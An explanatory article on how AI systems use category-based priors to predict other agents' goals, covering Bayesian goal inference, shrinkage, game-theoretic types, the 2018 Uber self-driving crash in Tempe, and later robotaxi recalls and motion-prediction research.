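# Category-based priors when AI systems predict what other agents will do

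## How a type label becomes a prediction about an individual

A category-based prior is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to another agent's goals or actions based only on a label, before it observes what that agent is doing. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a vehicle with a driver, or a computer program. Software uses these priors wherever it has to anticipate others, including in automated driving, robotics, games, survey research and online services.

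A driver comes up behind a woman cycling near the kerb. The driver has never seen her before but expects that she will probably carry straight on for the next few seconds, because people on bicycles mostly do. Then she drifts a little towards the middle of the road. The driver's general knowledge about cyclists still suggests that she will carry straight on, but this one small observation of her suggests that she may not.

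"Cyclist" is the type label, the category that the driver (or driving software) assigns to her. The expectation that she will ride on comes from the category-based prior. Her drift is individuating evidence, meaning information about this particular agent. In other settings, this evidence might be a person's past answers to a questionnaire. Combining the prior with the evidence gives a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. If she is in fact about to cross the road in the middle of the block, she is an atypical individual, meaning an agent whose goals or behaviour are rare or absent among others with the same type label. The driver can't identify such people in advance from the label alone.

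### Bayes' rule for goals

Probability theory has a standard recipe for the combination. For a goal g, a label c and a run of observed actions a:

P(g | a, c) ∝ P(a | g, c) × P(g | c)

P(g | c) is the prior, which is how common the goal is among agents with this label. P(a | g, c) is the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if an agent with this label had this goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, one calculates the product for every goal on the list and divides each product by their total.

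The label affects both factors in the formula. It determines how common each goal is assumed to be and how the agent is expected to pursue it, since cyclists and pedestrians cross a road at different speeds and along different paths. A wrong label can therefore make both factors inaccurate.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of cyclists on this stretch cross the road and the rest ride on. At any given moment, a cyclist who is crossing has a 50% chance of moving towards the centre line (a "sideways step"). A cyclist who is riding on has a 10% chance, because of potholes, drains and ordinary wobble. A sideways step is therefore five times as likely if the cyclist is crossing. Out of 1,000 cyclists, 20 are crossing, and 10 of those step sideways. Of the 980 who are riding on, 98 do too. So 10 of the 108 cyclists who step sideways are crossing, or about 9%. Each further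 sideways step multiplies the odds that a cyclist is crossing by five again.

| Sideways steps seen | Probability that she is crossing | Probability that her next move is another sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 14% |
| 2 | 34% | 24% |
| 3 | 72% | 39% |

The last column forecasts her behaviour by averaging the 50% and the 10%, each weighted by the current probability of the corresponding goal. The calculation treats each step as separate evidence. If she is steering round a parked van, all three steps have the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one step would, and 72% is too high.

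People seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, paused the film at chosen points and asked how likely each goal was. Their model is the rule above with the maze in place of the label. It assumes that agents mostly take efficient routes, works out what each goal would lead an agent to do, and then infers the goal from the path (hence "inverse planning"). The volunteers' answers followed the model closely. When the path suited two goals equally well, they rated them about equally likely, and one step past the obstacle was enough for them to decide between the two. When the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap in it, they rated the goal beyond the gap less likely. The volunteers knew only that each dot was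 an alien, so the experiment is good evidence about how people update but little evidence about the priors they hold for different kinds of people.

How much one step should count depends on how efficient the model assumes people are. Baker and colleagues set this with a single number. When it is high, any departure from the shortest path to a goal is strong evidence against that goal, and when it is low, the departure hardly matters. The factor of five in the cyclist example is a similar assumption. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a system that models people as planning only some way ahead, acting, and planning again, rather than as perfect planners with a bit of noise added. A dead end or a doubling back therefore need not count against the goal it was meant to serve. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory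 of Mind* (2025) still starts from a goal prior and a noisy rule for choosing actions and inverts them with Bayes' rule, but it also infers the agent's beliefs.

A prior over goals can come from an individual's situation instead of a category. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a goal's prior probability falls as the effort needed to reach it rises, so nearby goals start out more likely. Applied to road traffic, this prior would use a cyclist's own position to give her a higher starting probability of crossing if she is waiting at a crossing point than if she is in the middle of a block.

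### Three ways to fail

An atypical individual can lose out in three ways under this scheme, and each calls for a different repair.

There may be too little evidence to overcome the prior. After one sideways step, the probability that the woman is crossing is 9%, and a system that reacts only when crossing is the likelier explanation will wait for the third step, which may be too late. The 9% estimate is right on average, since about nine in a hundred cyclists who make one such step are crossing, but it is badly wrong about her. More observation would help, and so would a lower threshold for caution, because a car can slow down for a 9% chance if being wrong would do enough harm.

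A system may discard or underweight evidence it has. Suppose it uses only the prior and the latest movement at each moment. It then gives a probability of 9% after the third step, the same as after the first. Baker and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which takes the goal to be whatever the agent last moved towards, as a rival to their model. They designed some of their mazes so that the rule and the model would make different predictions. Underweighting is harder to notice. If a system gives each step half its proper weight, counting a factor of five as its square root (about 2.2), three steps bring the probability to 19% instead of 72%.

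Learned systems can come to judge individuals by their group label even if nobody writes a rule telling them to. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) describes a simulated market in which a learning program predicts whether each agent will bring wood or stone to sell. The agents differ in skill, and the program was able to learn individual skills very accurately. The researchers then added group labels. Most members of one group were good at mining stone, and most members of the other were good at chopping wood. The program quickly came to expect stone from the first group and wood from the second, although all the information about individuals was still available. The paper's explanation is that a group label is quicker to learn than many separate skills, and that the agents were learning too. Once the program expected stone from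 a group, its members could begin to conform, which removed the signal from which the program might have learnt who was good at what. Using a label as a shortcut can therefore make its predictions come true, at least in a market where agents adapt to the predictor.

The worst case is a prior that gives the true goal a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero however many sideways steps the model observes. If the chance of crossing starts at even one in a million, nine sideways steps raise it to about 66%. Leaving a goal off the model's list of possible goals or behaviours has the same effect as giving it zero probability, and a model whose list omits the true one is called misspecified.

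Such a model can still look confident. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, so the wrong goal that fits best gets the probability that should go to the missing one. If the list includes "turning at the next junction" but not "crossing", three sideways steps will make the model increasingly confident of a turn. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a known weakness of methods that choose between a fixed set of behaviours is that the probabilities alone cannot reveal that the set is wrong. The survey also reports that in a simulated pursuit game, a program played well against agents whose true behaviour was not on its list, as long as the list included something sufficiently similar.

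Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study an observer that holds a list of possible behaviours for another player and updates by Bayes' rule after each move. The observer's predictions eventually become correct if the other player sticks to one behaviour, that behaviour is on the list, and every listed behaviour starts with a probability above zero. They also give a simple case where this fails. One listed behaviour always chooses action A, the other always chooses B, and the player switches between them at random. Once both actions have occurred, both behaviours have been ruled out, so each has probability zero and the posterior is undefined.

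Sampling can also reduce a goal's probability to zero. Tracking every goal often takes too much computation, so programs keep a limited sample of hypotheses and drop those that fit badly. If a program draws thirty hypotheses from the cyclist's prior, which gives "crossing" a 2% probability, there is more than a 50% chance that none of them will be "crossing". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues guard against this with a step that proposes goals close to the agent's latest position, which can bring back a goal the program had dropped.

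### Why the group average is often the better guess

After all this it may seem odd that anyone relies on labels. The reason is that a few observations of one individual are a poor guide too, and often a worse one. This is easiest to see where the thing to predict is a quantity, such as a walking speed or a test score, and not a choice from a list of goals. The best simple estimate is then a compromise between the individual's own average and the average of the group:

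estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = t / (t + s/n)

Here t is the true variance between members of the group, s is the noise variance between single observations of the same person, and n is the number of observations. Statisticians call the pull towards the group average shrinkage.

With t = 4 and s = 16, one observation gives the individual's own average a weight of 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. Four observations give 0.5, and sixteen give 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the group averages 50, the estimate for a newcomer is 52 after a single score of 60, and 58 if she averages 60 over sixteen attempts. The label matters most when members of the group are much alike or when observations are few and noisy, and its influence fades only as the system collects evidence about the individual.

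A well-known baseball example shows how heavily it can be right to rely on a group average when predicting an individual's results. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average (the share of his at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the year. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reprints the numbers. The mean of the 18 early averages was .265. As a forecast for every player, it was closer than the player's own early average in 14 of the 18 cases, and its total squared error was about a third as large. Thurman Munson, for example, started at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of the season. Even after 45 at-bats, the fitted formula for combining the two averages gave a player's own average a weight of only about 0.21.

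The atypical individual in the table is Roberto Clemente, later a member of the Hall of Fame. He began at .400, the shrinkage formula predicted .290, and he hit .346. Efron used the name "Clemente Problem" for the difficulty of protecting such cases from too much group information. Shrinkage made Clemente's forecast only slightly worse, since the formula's prediction was .056 too low and his raw early average was .054 too high. The usual formula moves every estimate towards the mean by the same proportion of its distance, so the estimates furthest from the mean move the most. Shrinkage lowers the total error over the group, but it can make the forecast worse for particular members.

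Pericchi and Perez trace this to the shape of the prior. The usual bell curve has thin tails, so it treats very unusual people as almost impossible. Widening the curve doesn't solve the problem, because it also weakens the pull toward the group for ordinary players. They propose priors with heavier tails. The double exponential limits how strong the pull can get. With the Cauchy distribution, the pull fades as the individual's record moves further from the group, so a sufficiently exceptional record is left almost unadjusted. Near the middle, both pull slightly harder than the bell curve does. A system built this way uses the label for people who look typical and stops relying on it for people who plainly aren't, though it still needs enough observations to tell the two apart.

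### Where the word "type" comes from

"Type" in this sense comes from game theory. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to analyse games in which the players lack information about each other, such as two competing firms that do not know one another's costs. Modelling their expectations directly leads to an endless regress, because each firm must form expectations about the other's costs, then about the other's expectations, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress by supposing that chance draws each player from a population of "types". A type includes everything relevant about the player, such as resources, preferences and knowledge; Harsanyi speaks of "physical, social, and psychological attributes". Each player knows their own type but in general not the other's, and everybody knows the probabilities that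 governed the draw.

A type in Harsanyi's sense is detailed and hidden from the other players, while a type label is coarse and visible. In his terms, "cyclist" is closer to the population from which chance draws the player, and the woman's intention to cross is part of her type. Albrecht and colleagues, who learned this from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, say that the assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities was controversial at the time. A category-based prior similarly requires someone to know, or guess, how often cyclists cross.

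Researchers in artificial intelligence later adopted the idea for programs that must deal with unfamiliar partners or opponents. Learning a stranger's behaviour from scratch takes many observations. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes an alternative in which the program starts with a list of types, each fully specifying how an agent behaves, and a prior probability for each type. The program then plans its actions using the types that best fit the behaviour it has observed so far. If the right type is on the list, a few moves may be enough to identify it.

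Albrecht and colleagues tested how much the choice of prior matters. They ran 78 simple two-player games with ten ways of setting the prior, always keeping the opponent's true type on the list. The program often identified the type within three to five rounds, but its long-run payoffs could still differ significantly depending on the prior, because the prior had influenced its opening moves and the opponent had already adapted to them.

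## The 2018 Uber crash: a test car that assigned goals by object class

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle. This was the first death involving an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was driving the car at about 45 miles per hour, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

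The car's radar detected the pedestrian in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her from then on but never correctly predicted where she was going.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's log from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main account of the crash. It lists the labels the software gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her, with times to a tenth of a second.

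### How the software predicted a path

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and labeled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

The software then used the label to assign the object a goal. An object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. The software generated several possible paths from this goal and the object's tracking history (the places where it had already detected the object), and updated the paths with each new position. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan, usually by slowing or steering gently.

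The assigned goal did the job of a category-based prior, although the NTSB describes it as a typical goal and not as a set of probabilities. The tracking history was the individuating evidence. On paper, then, the design used both. Three rules determined what happened to Herzberg:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had only just appeared.
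- Objects labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated them as standing still, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were already in the car's path.
- Pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still predict that they would cross, based on their observed speed, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

The first rule is hard to defend. When Uber's software changed an object's label, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, even though where an object was a second ago does not depend on whether it is a bicycle or a car.

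The third rule received most of the press attention. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. That is slightly too strong, since the software could have predicted the crossing if it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one at any point.

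### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right side of the road. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she covered roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, at a brisk walking pace of a little over 5 feet per second.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history in use | Predicted path |
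|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Since 4.2 | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between standing still and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | Standing still |
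| 2.5 | Bicycle | Since 2.6 | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None | In the car's lane |

The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected her as an unknown object, and the software treated her as a new object. It had no earlier position to compare, so it could not calculate her velocity. For the next second it predicted that she would stay where she was, while she walked about five feet.

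At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "vehicle", and the software stopped using that second of movement. By 3.9 seconds, it had a short history under the new label. It combined this with the usual goal of a vehicle and predicted that the pedestrian would travel up the left through lane, alongside the Volvo. She had just stepped into that lane and was walking across it.

The software then switched her label back and forth several times in about a second. After each switch it treated her as stationary, and whenever a label lasted, it again predicted that she would follow the lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the car kept going. It planned to slow down only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

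The period from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact suggests that the lost history, the usual explanation, was not the only problem. The log lists only changes and shows no new label in that time, so "bicycle" apparently held for just over a second. Herzberg walked about five more feet towards the Volvo's lane, and the software could use those positions, yet the predicted path remained the left through lane. The NTSB cautions that the prediction depended on many factors that its table leaves out. Still, the software seems to have discarded most of the evidence about her and given the remaining second of sideways movement too little weight compared with the typical goal of a bicycle.

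At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label went back to "other". The pedestrian was now partly in the Volvo's lane, and the software, which treated her as stationary, planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, it labelled her a bicycle again, placed her fully in the car's path and calculated that it could no longer steer round her. It detected an emergency for the first time, based on where she already was, because it had no history of her movement from which to predict that she was crossing.

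Herzberg may not have been an unusual case. Someone walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side at night, doesn't fit neatly into either "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", and that may have contributed to the unstable labels. But a person on foot in the middle of a wide road is probably trying to get to one side of it. Good statistics about pedestrians in that position would have made crossing the most likely goal. The software's list of goals did not include crossing, so its model was misspecified in the sense of the previous section.

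Uber had reason to know about the gap. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between intersections. The company trained them for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. In a statement attached to the report, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, adds that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. The goal the system left out is therefore common among pedestrians who are killed.

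### Why the car did not brake

A warning 1.2 seconds before impact still left time to slow the car, but Uber had designed the software not to use that time. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. During that second, the software was supposed to check that the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason.

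When the second was up, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software could brake up to its limit only to prevent a crash altogether, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing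 centre, ran a physical test with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In most versions of the simulation, the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear. Uber's software recognised the emergency very late, but braking immediately could still have helped, and the rules on braking lost most of that benefit.

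### The operator and the company

Video from inside the car shows that Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before the crash and looked back at the road about 1 second before it. She had looked there 23 times in the previous three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her phone was playing a television show throughout the trip.

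She would probably have had time to act. The road was lit, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge the company.

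Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

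The Board identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributes all three to a poor safety culture. Other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, according to the Board. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

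### How far the label error explains the death

The software did nothing during the first 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds before impact because of the labels it gave Herzberg and the goals it attached to them. She stepped into the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. A full stop from its speed took 2.1 seconds, so with a correct prediction at that point the car could have stopped comfortably short of her. She would probably have survived without the prediction error. She would probably also have survived if the operator had been paying attention, or if the car had been run with working emergency brakes.

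The Board addressed the labels in a separate finding, not in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber did not adequately manage its software's known limits, including the inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The Board reasoned that recognising objects is difficult for any automated driving system and that a system still in development will make mistakes, so the developer has to provide other layers of protection.

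That argument is persuasive for the unstable labels, which came from imperfect perception, but less so for the rules that turned those labels into predictions. Someone at Uber chose to drop the tracking history whenever the label changed, and to treat unknown objects as stationary. These rules would have produced bad predictions on any road where the classifier was unsure, and an attentive operator would only have compensated for them. They were also easier to get right than a classifier that always labels a woman with a bicycle consistently.

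The treatment of "other" is particularly odd from a safety point of view. When software cannot identify an object, its prediction of what the object will do next should be less certain. Uber's rule instead made a definite prediction that such objects would not move.

### The revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then the software no longer discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it used both the label and the full history to predict a path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, which the earlier version could not do.

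Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software was driving. It went back to two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through a September 2018 version of the software to assess the effect of its changes. Uber reported that this version would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It said the software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

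The simulation was the company's own and does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical document from the same investigation, notes that the September version contained other changes. The new software also labeled Herzberg correctly early on, so the result is little evidence of how it would have handled a label that kept switching, the situation the first fix was for. The log gives some reason for doubt, because during the second when her label stayed "bicycle", the old software had a usable history and still predicted that she would follow the lane.

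### Unstable labels in other cars

Labels were also unstable in a large set of recordings released by Lyft's self-driving unit. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, found that 2.1% of all tracked objects in the recordings changed their most likely label while under observation. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another. In one case, the software labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person waited to cross right next to the self-driving vehicle. Smoothing the labels with a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches, because the wrong labels usually lasted longer than that.

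A classifier normally calculates a probability for every class, but most prediction software receives only the most likely class. The researchers built a predictor called HAICU that instead takes in all the probabilities at each moment, along with the object's movements. Suppose a classifier gives Herzberg a 40% chance of being a vehicle and a 35% chance of being a bicycle, and a moment later the two figures swap. Software that uses only the top label would switch from treating her as a vehicle to treating her as a bicycle, but HAICU's input would barely change.

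Five years later, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reported that most prediction software still ignored this kind of uncertainty. The researchers connected HAICU and a very similar predictor without class probabilities to the same planning software, and let each drive a simulated car among vehicles that reacted to it. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with the other predictor. The test recordings contained no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its main advantage. The researchers attribute its better score to more realistic estimates of its own uncertainty.

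They also tried a rule that uses no labels and assumes that everything will keep moving at its current speed and in its current direction. It scored 0.72, well ahead of the second predictor. Many of the test scenes involved steady movement, which favours such a rule. Herzberg also crossed at a fairly constant walking pace in Tempe, so with an unbroken record of her positions, the rule would probably have predicted that she was about to walk in front of the car.

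## Wheelchair users, towed trucks and long buses: road users unlike their class

In 2015, Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, tested several machine-learning models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She gave them the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. All of the models would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the retrained models made the same decision "with greater confidence", as she recalls in *We Count*, a talk she gave during the pandemic.

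This is her own account, and she has published no data to support it. She does not name the models or say how she presented her friend to them or measured their confidence. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes this way of moving in more detail but does not mention the test. In the article the friend is a man called Adam, who has cerebral palsy. He pushes himself along with his feet, faster than most people walk, and cranes his neck to see where he is going. People misjudge him too, and strangers at crossings sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement.

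In a later brief for an American disability rights organisation, *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura (2022) treats the test as anecdotal evidence and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus doesn't mention this in her talk. She blames prediction, saying the extra data made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward. The difference matters because more pictures of wheelchair users should have helped if the models had failed to recognise a person.

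### How more data can make the error worse

A formula called the rule of succession shows how she could be right. Suppose a model has observed n wheelchair users, and every one of them moved forward. If it started by treating every share of backward movers from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the next wheelchair user moves backwards is 1/(n + 2). The formula in effect adds two imaginary people to the real ones, one who moved forward and one who moved backwards. The probability is 1/12, or about 8%, after 10 cases, and falls to 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, after 1,000.

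The 0.1% estimate is statistically sound. If one wheelchair user in 2,000 moves backwards, a sample of 1,000 will include nobody who does so about 61% of the time, and 0.1% is much closer to the true share than 8%. The extra data improve the model's predictions for wheelchair users in general but worsen them for this person, who does move backwards.

The car can still correct the prior by observing her movement, but this now takes longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car checks her direction every half second, and a reading of "backwards" is ten times as likely when she is moving backwards as when she is not.

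| Readings of "backwards" | Probability after 10 earlier cases | Probability after 1,000 earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 48% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

The model with more data needs about two more readings to reach the same conclusion. That takes a second, and a car at 25 miles per hour travels 37 feet in that time.

Including people like her in the data helps only somewhat. If 5 of the 1,000 recorded wheelchair users had moved backwards, the starting probability would be 6/1,002, or 0.6%, and two readings would raise it to 38%. Such people may also be missing from the training data because, as Treviranus points out, researchers routinely "clean" data by removing outliers as noise. A model trained on the remaining data may give backward movement zero probability, which no number of readings can raise.

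Her own remedy is an early prototype she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve, where the typical cases are, so the model has to learn from the edges. As a result, the model underestimates how common typical behaviour is. This may be acceptable in a car if it leads to some unnecessary braking.

### Two vehicles that misled the software

Treviranus's test did not put anyone in front of a real car, but two recalls in the United States followed real collisions in which the software mispredicted vehicles that moved in unusual ways.

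On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a joint. Cruise described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed down, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

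The rear section was in plain view and slowing. Since the two halves of a bus have to travel together, the software could have inferred that the front was slowing too. Instead, it predicted the rear's motion from an assumption about the front, which was hidden from its sensors. The label doesn't seem to have been too coarse, because the software had identified the vehicle as having two linked sections, which is more specific than "bus" or "vehicle". The expectation attached to that class outweighed what the sensors detected.

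Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release that January. It updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause. It called the circumstances rare, but articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so only the sequence of events was rare.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road. The pickup was angled partly into the next lane, where a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

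Waymo gave less detail than Cruise about what went wrong. It told the regulator that its software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track, but it did not explain what the software had predicted. The wording suggests that the software predicted towed vehicles would line up behind whatever was towing them, which would have moved this pickup out of the Waymo car's lane. Waymo calls the angle "persistent", so the pickup's own movement was probably good evidence against that prediction.

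The second collision shows a drawback of giving every car the same predictor. Waymo's cars shared their software, so if one mispredicted a vehicle's path, the next was likely to make the same mistake. Human drivers differ, so a second driver might well have given the pickup more room. The recall covered 444 systems, and Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024, about a month after the collisions.

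### How motion predictors use class

The two filings describe errors but not how the software works. Research papers give more detail on how a predictor uses class. The Motion Transformer, a widely copied design from 2022, was trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic scenes in which every road user is labelled as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The model receives about one second of past movement and predicts the next eight seconds.

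The predictor takes a road user's class as an input, along with position, size, heading and speed, and also uses it to select the candidate endpoints it starts from. In *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues made these candidates by taking the places where road users of each class had ended up, relative to where they began, grouping them into 64 clusters per class, and using the centre of each cluster as a candidate. For a new pedestrian, the model starts with the 64 pedestrian candidates, works out a path for each from the map, the surrounding traffic and this pedestrian's movement, and gives each path a probability.

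The candidates, called "spatial intention priors" in the paper, work much like a category-based prior. They don't rule out rare destinations, because the model can move a path away from the candidate it started from. But the clusters form where the training data are dense, so if a person does what almost nobody else in the class did, their destination may be far from every candidate.

On average, the clustering lowers the miss rate, which is the share of cases in which none of the final predicted paths ends close enough to the road user's actual position. When Shi and colleagues instead spaced the 64 candidates evenly over the same area, the miss rate rose from 16.7% to 19.7%. The full model's miss rate was 7.5% for pedestrians, 15.1% for vehicles and 17.9% for cyclists. When the model had to predict two interacting road users together, it missed 54% of the time for cyclists. There is no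 figure for wheelchair users. If they appear in the dataset, they presumably count as pedestrians, and a model could fail on all of them without much effect on the pedestrian score.

Newer systems have changed the candidate endpoints more than the way they use class. According to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), many of the 64 fixed endpoints are impossible in a given scene because the clustering that produced them ignored the road layout. The paper's method draws endpoints from the road map instead, but only for vehicles, since they mostly keep to lanes. This suits ordinary traffic but might well make predictions worse for a pickup straddling two lanes.

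*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates possible futures one at a time, each based partly on the earlier ones, instead of starting from preset endpoints. Training rewards the model for producing the future that actually happened as early in the sequence as possible, and for making the later ones different. This reduces a common fault in which a predictor produces only near-copies of the most likely path. A version of the method won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge. The model still takes the road user's type as an input.

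Another way to improve a predictor is to give it better evidence about the individual. In *LiMTR*, Oerlemans, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added the raw lidar points from each road user's body to the Motion Transformer, hoping to capture where a person is looking or a cyclist's arm signal. Average precision, a combined score for finding the right path and ranking it highly, improved by 2.0% for cyclists, 1.7% for pedestrians and 1.2% for vehicles. They take this as a sign that gaze or posture may help. But these gains are small, and the average distance between the best predicted path and the real one fell most for vehicles, by about 10%, compared with about 4% for cyclists and 2% for pedestrians. Cars have no posture, so the lidar may be supplying something simpler, such as a more exact outline.

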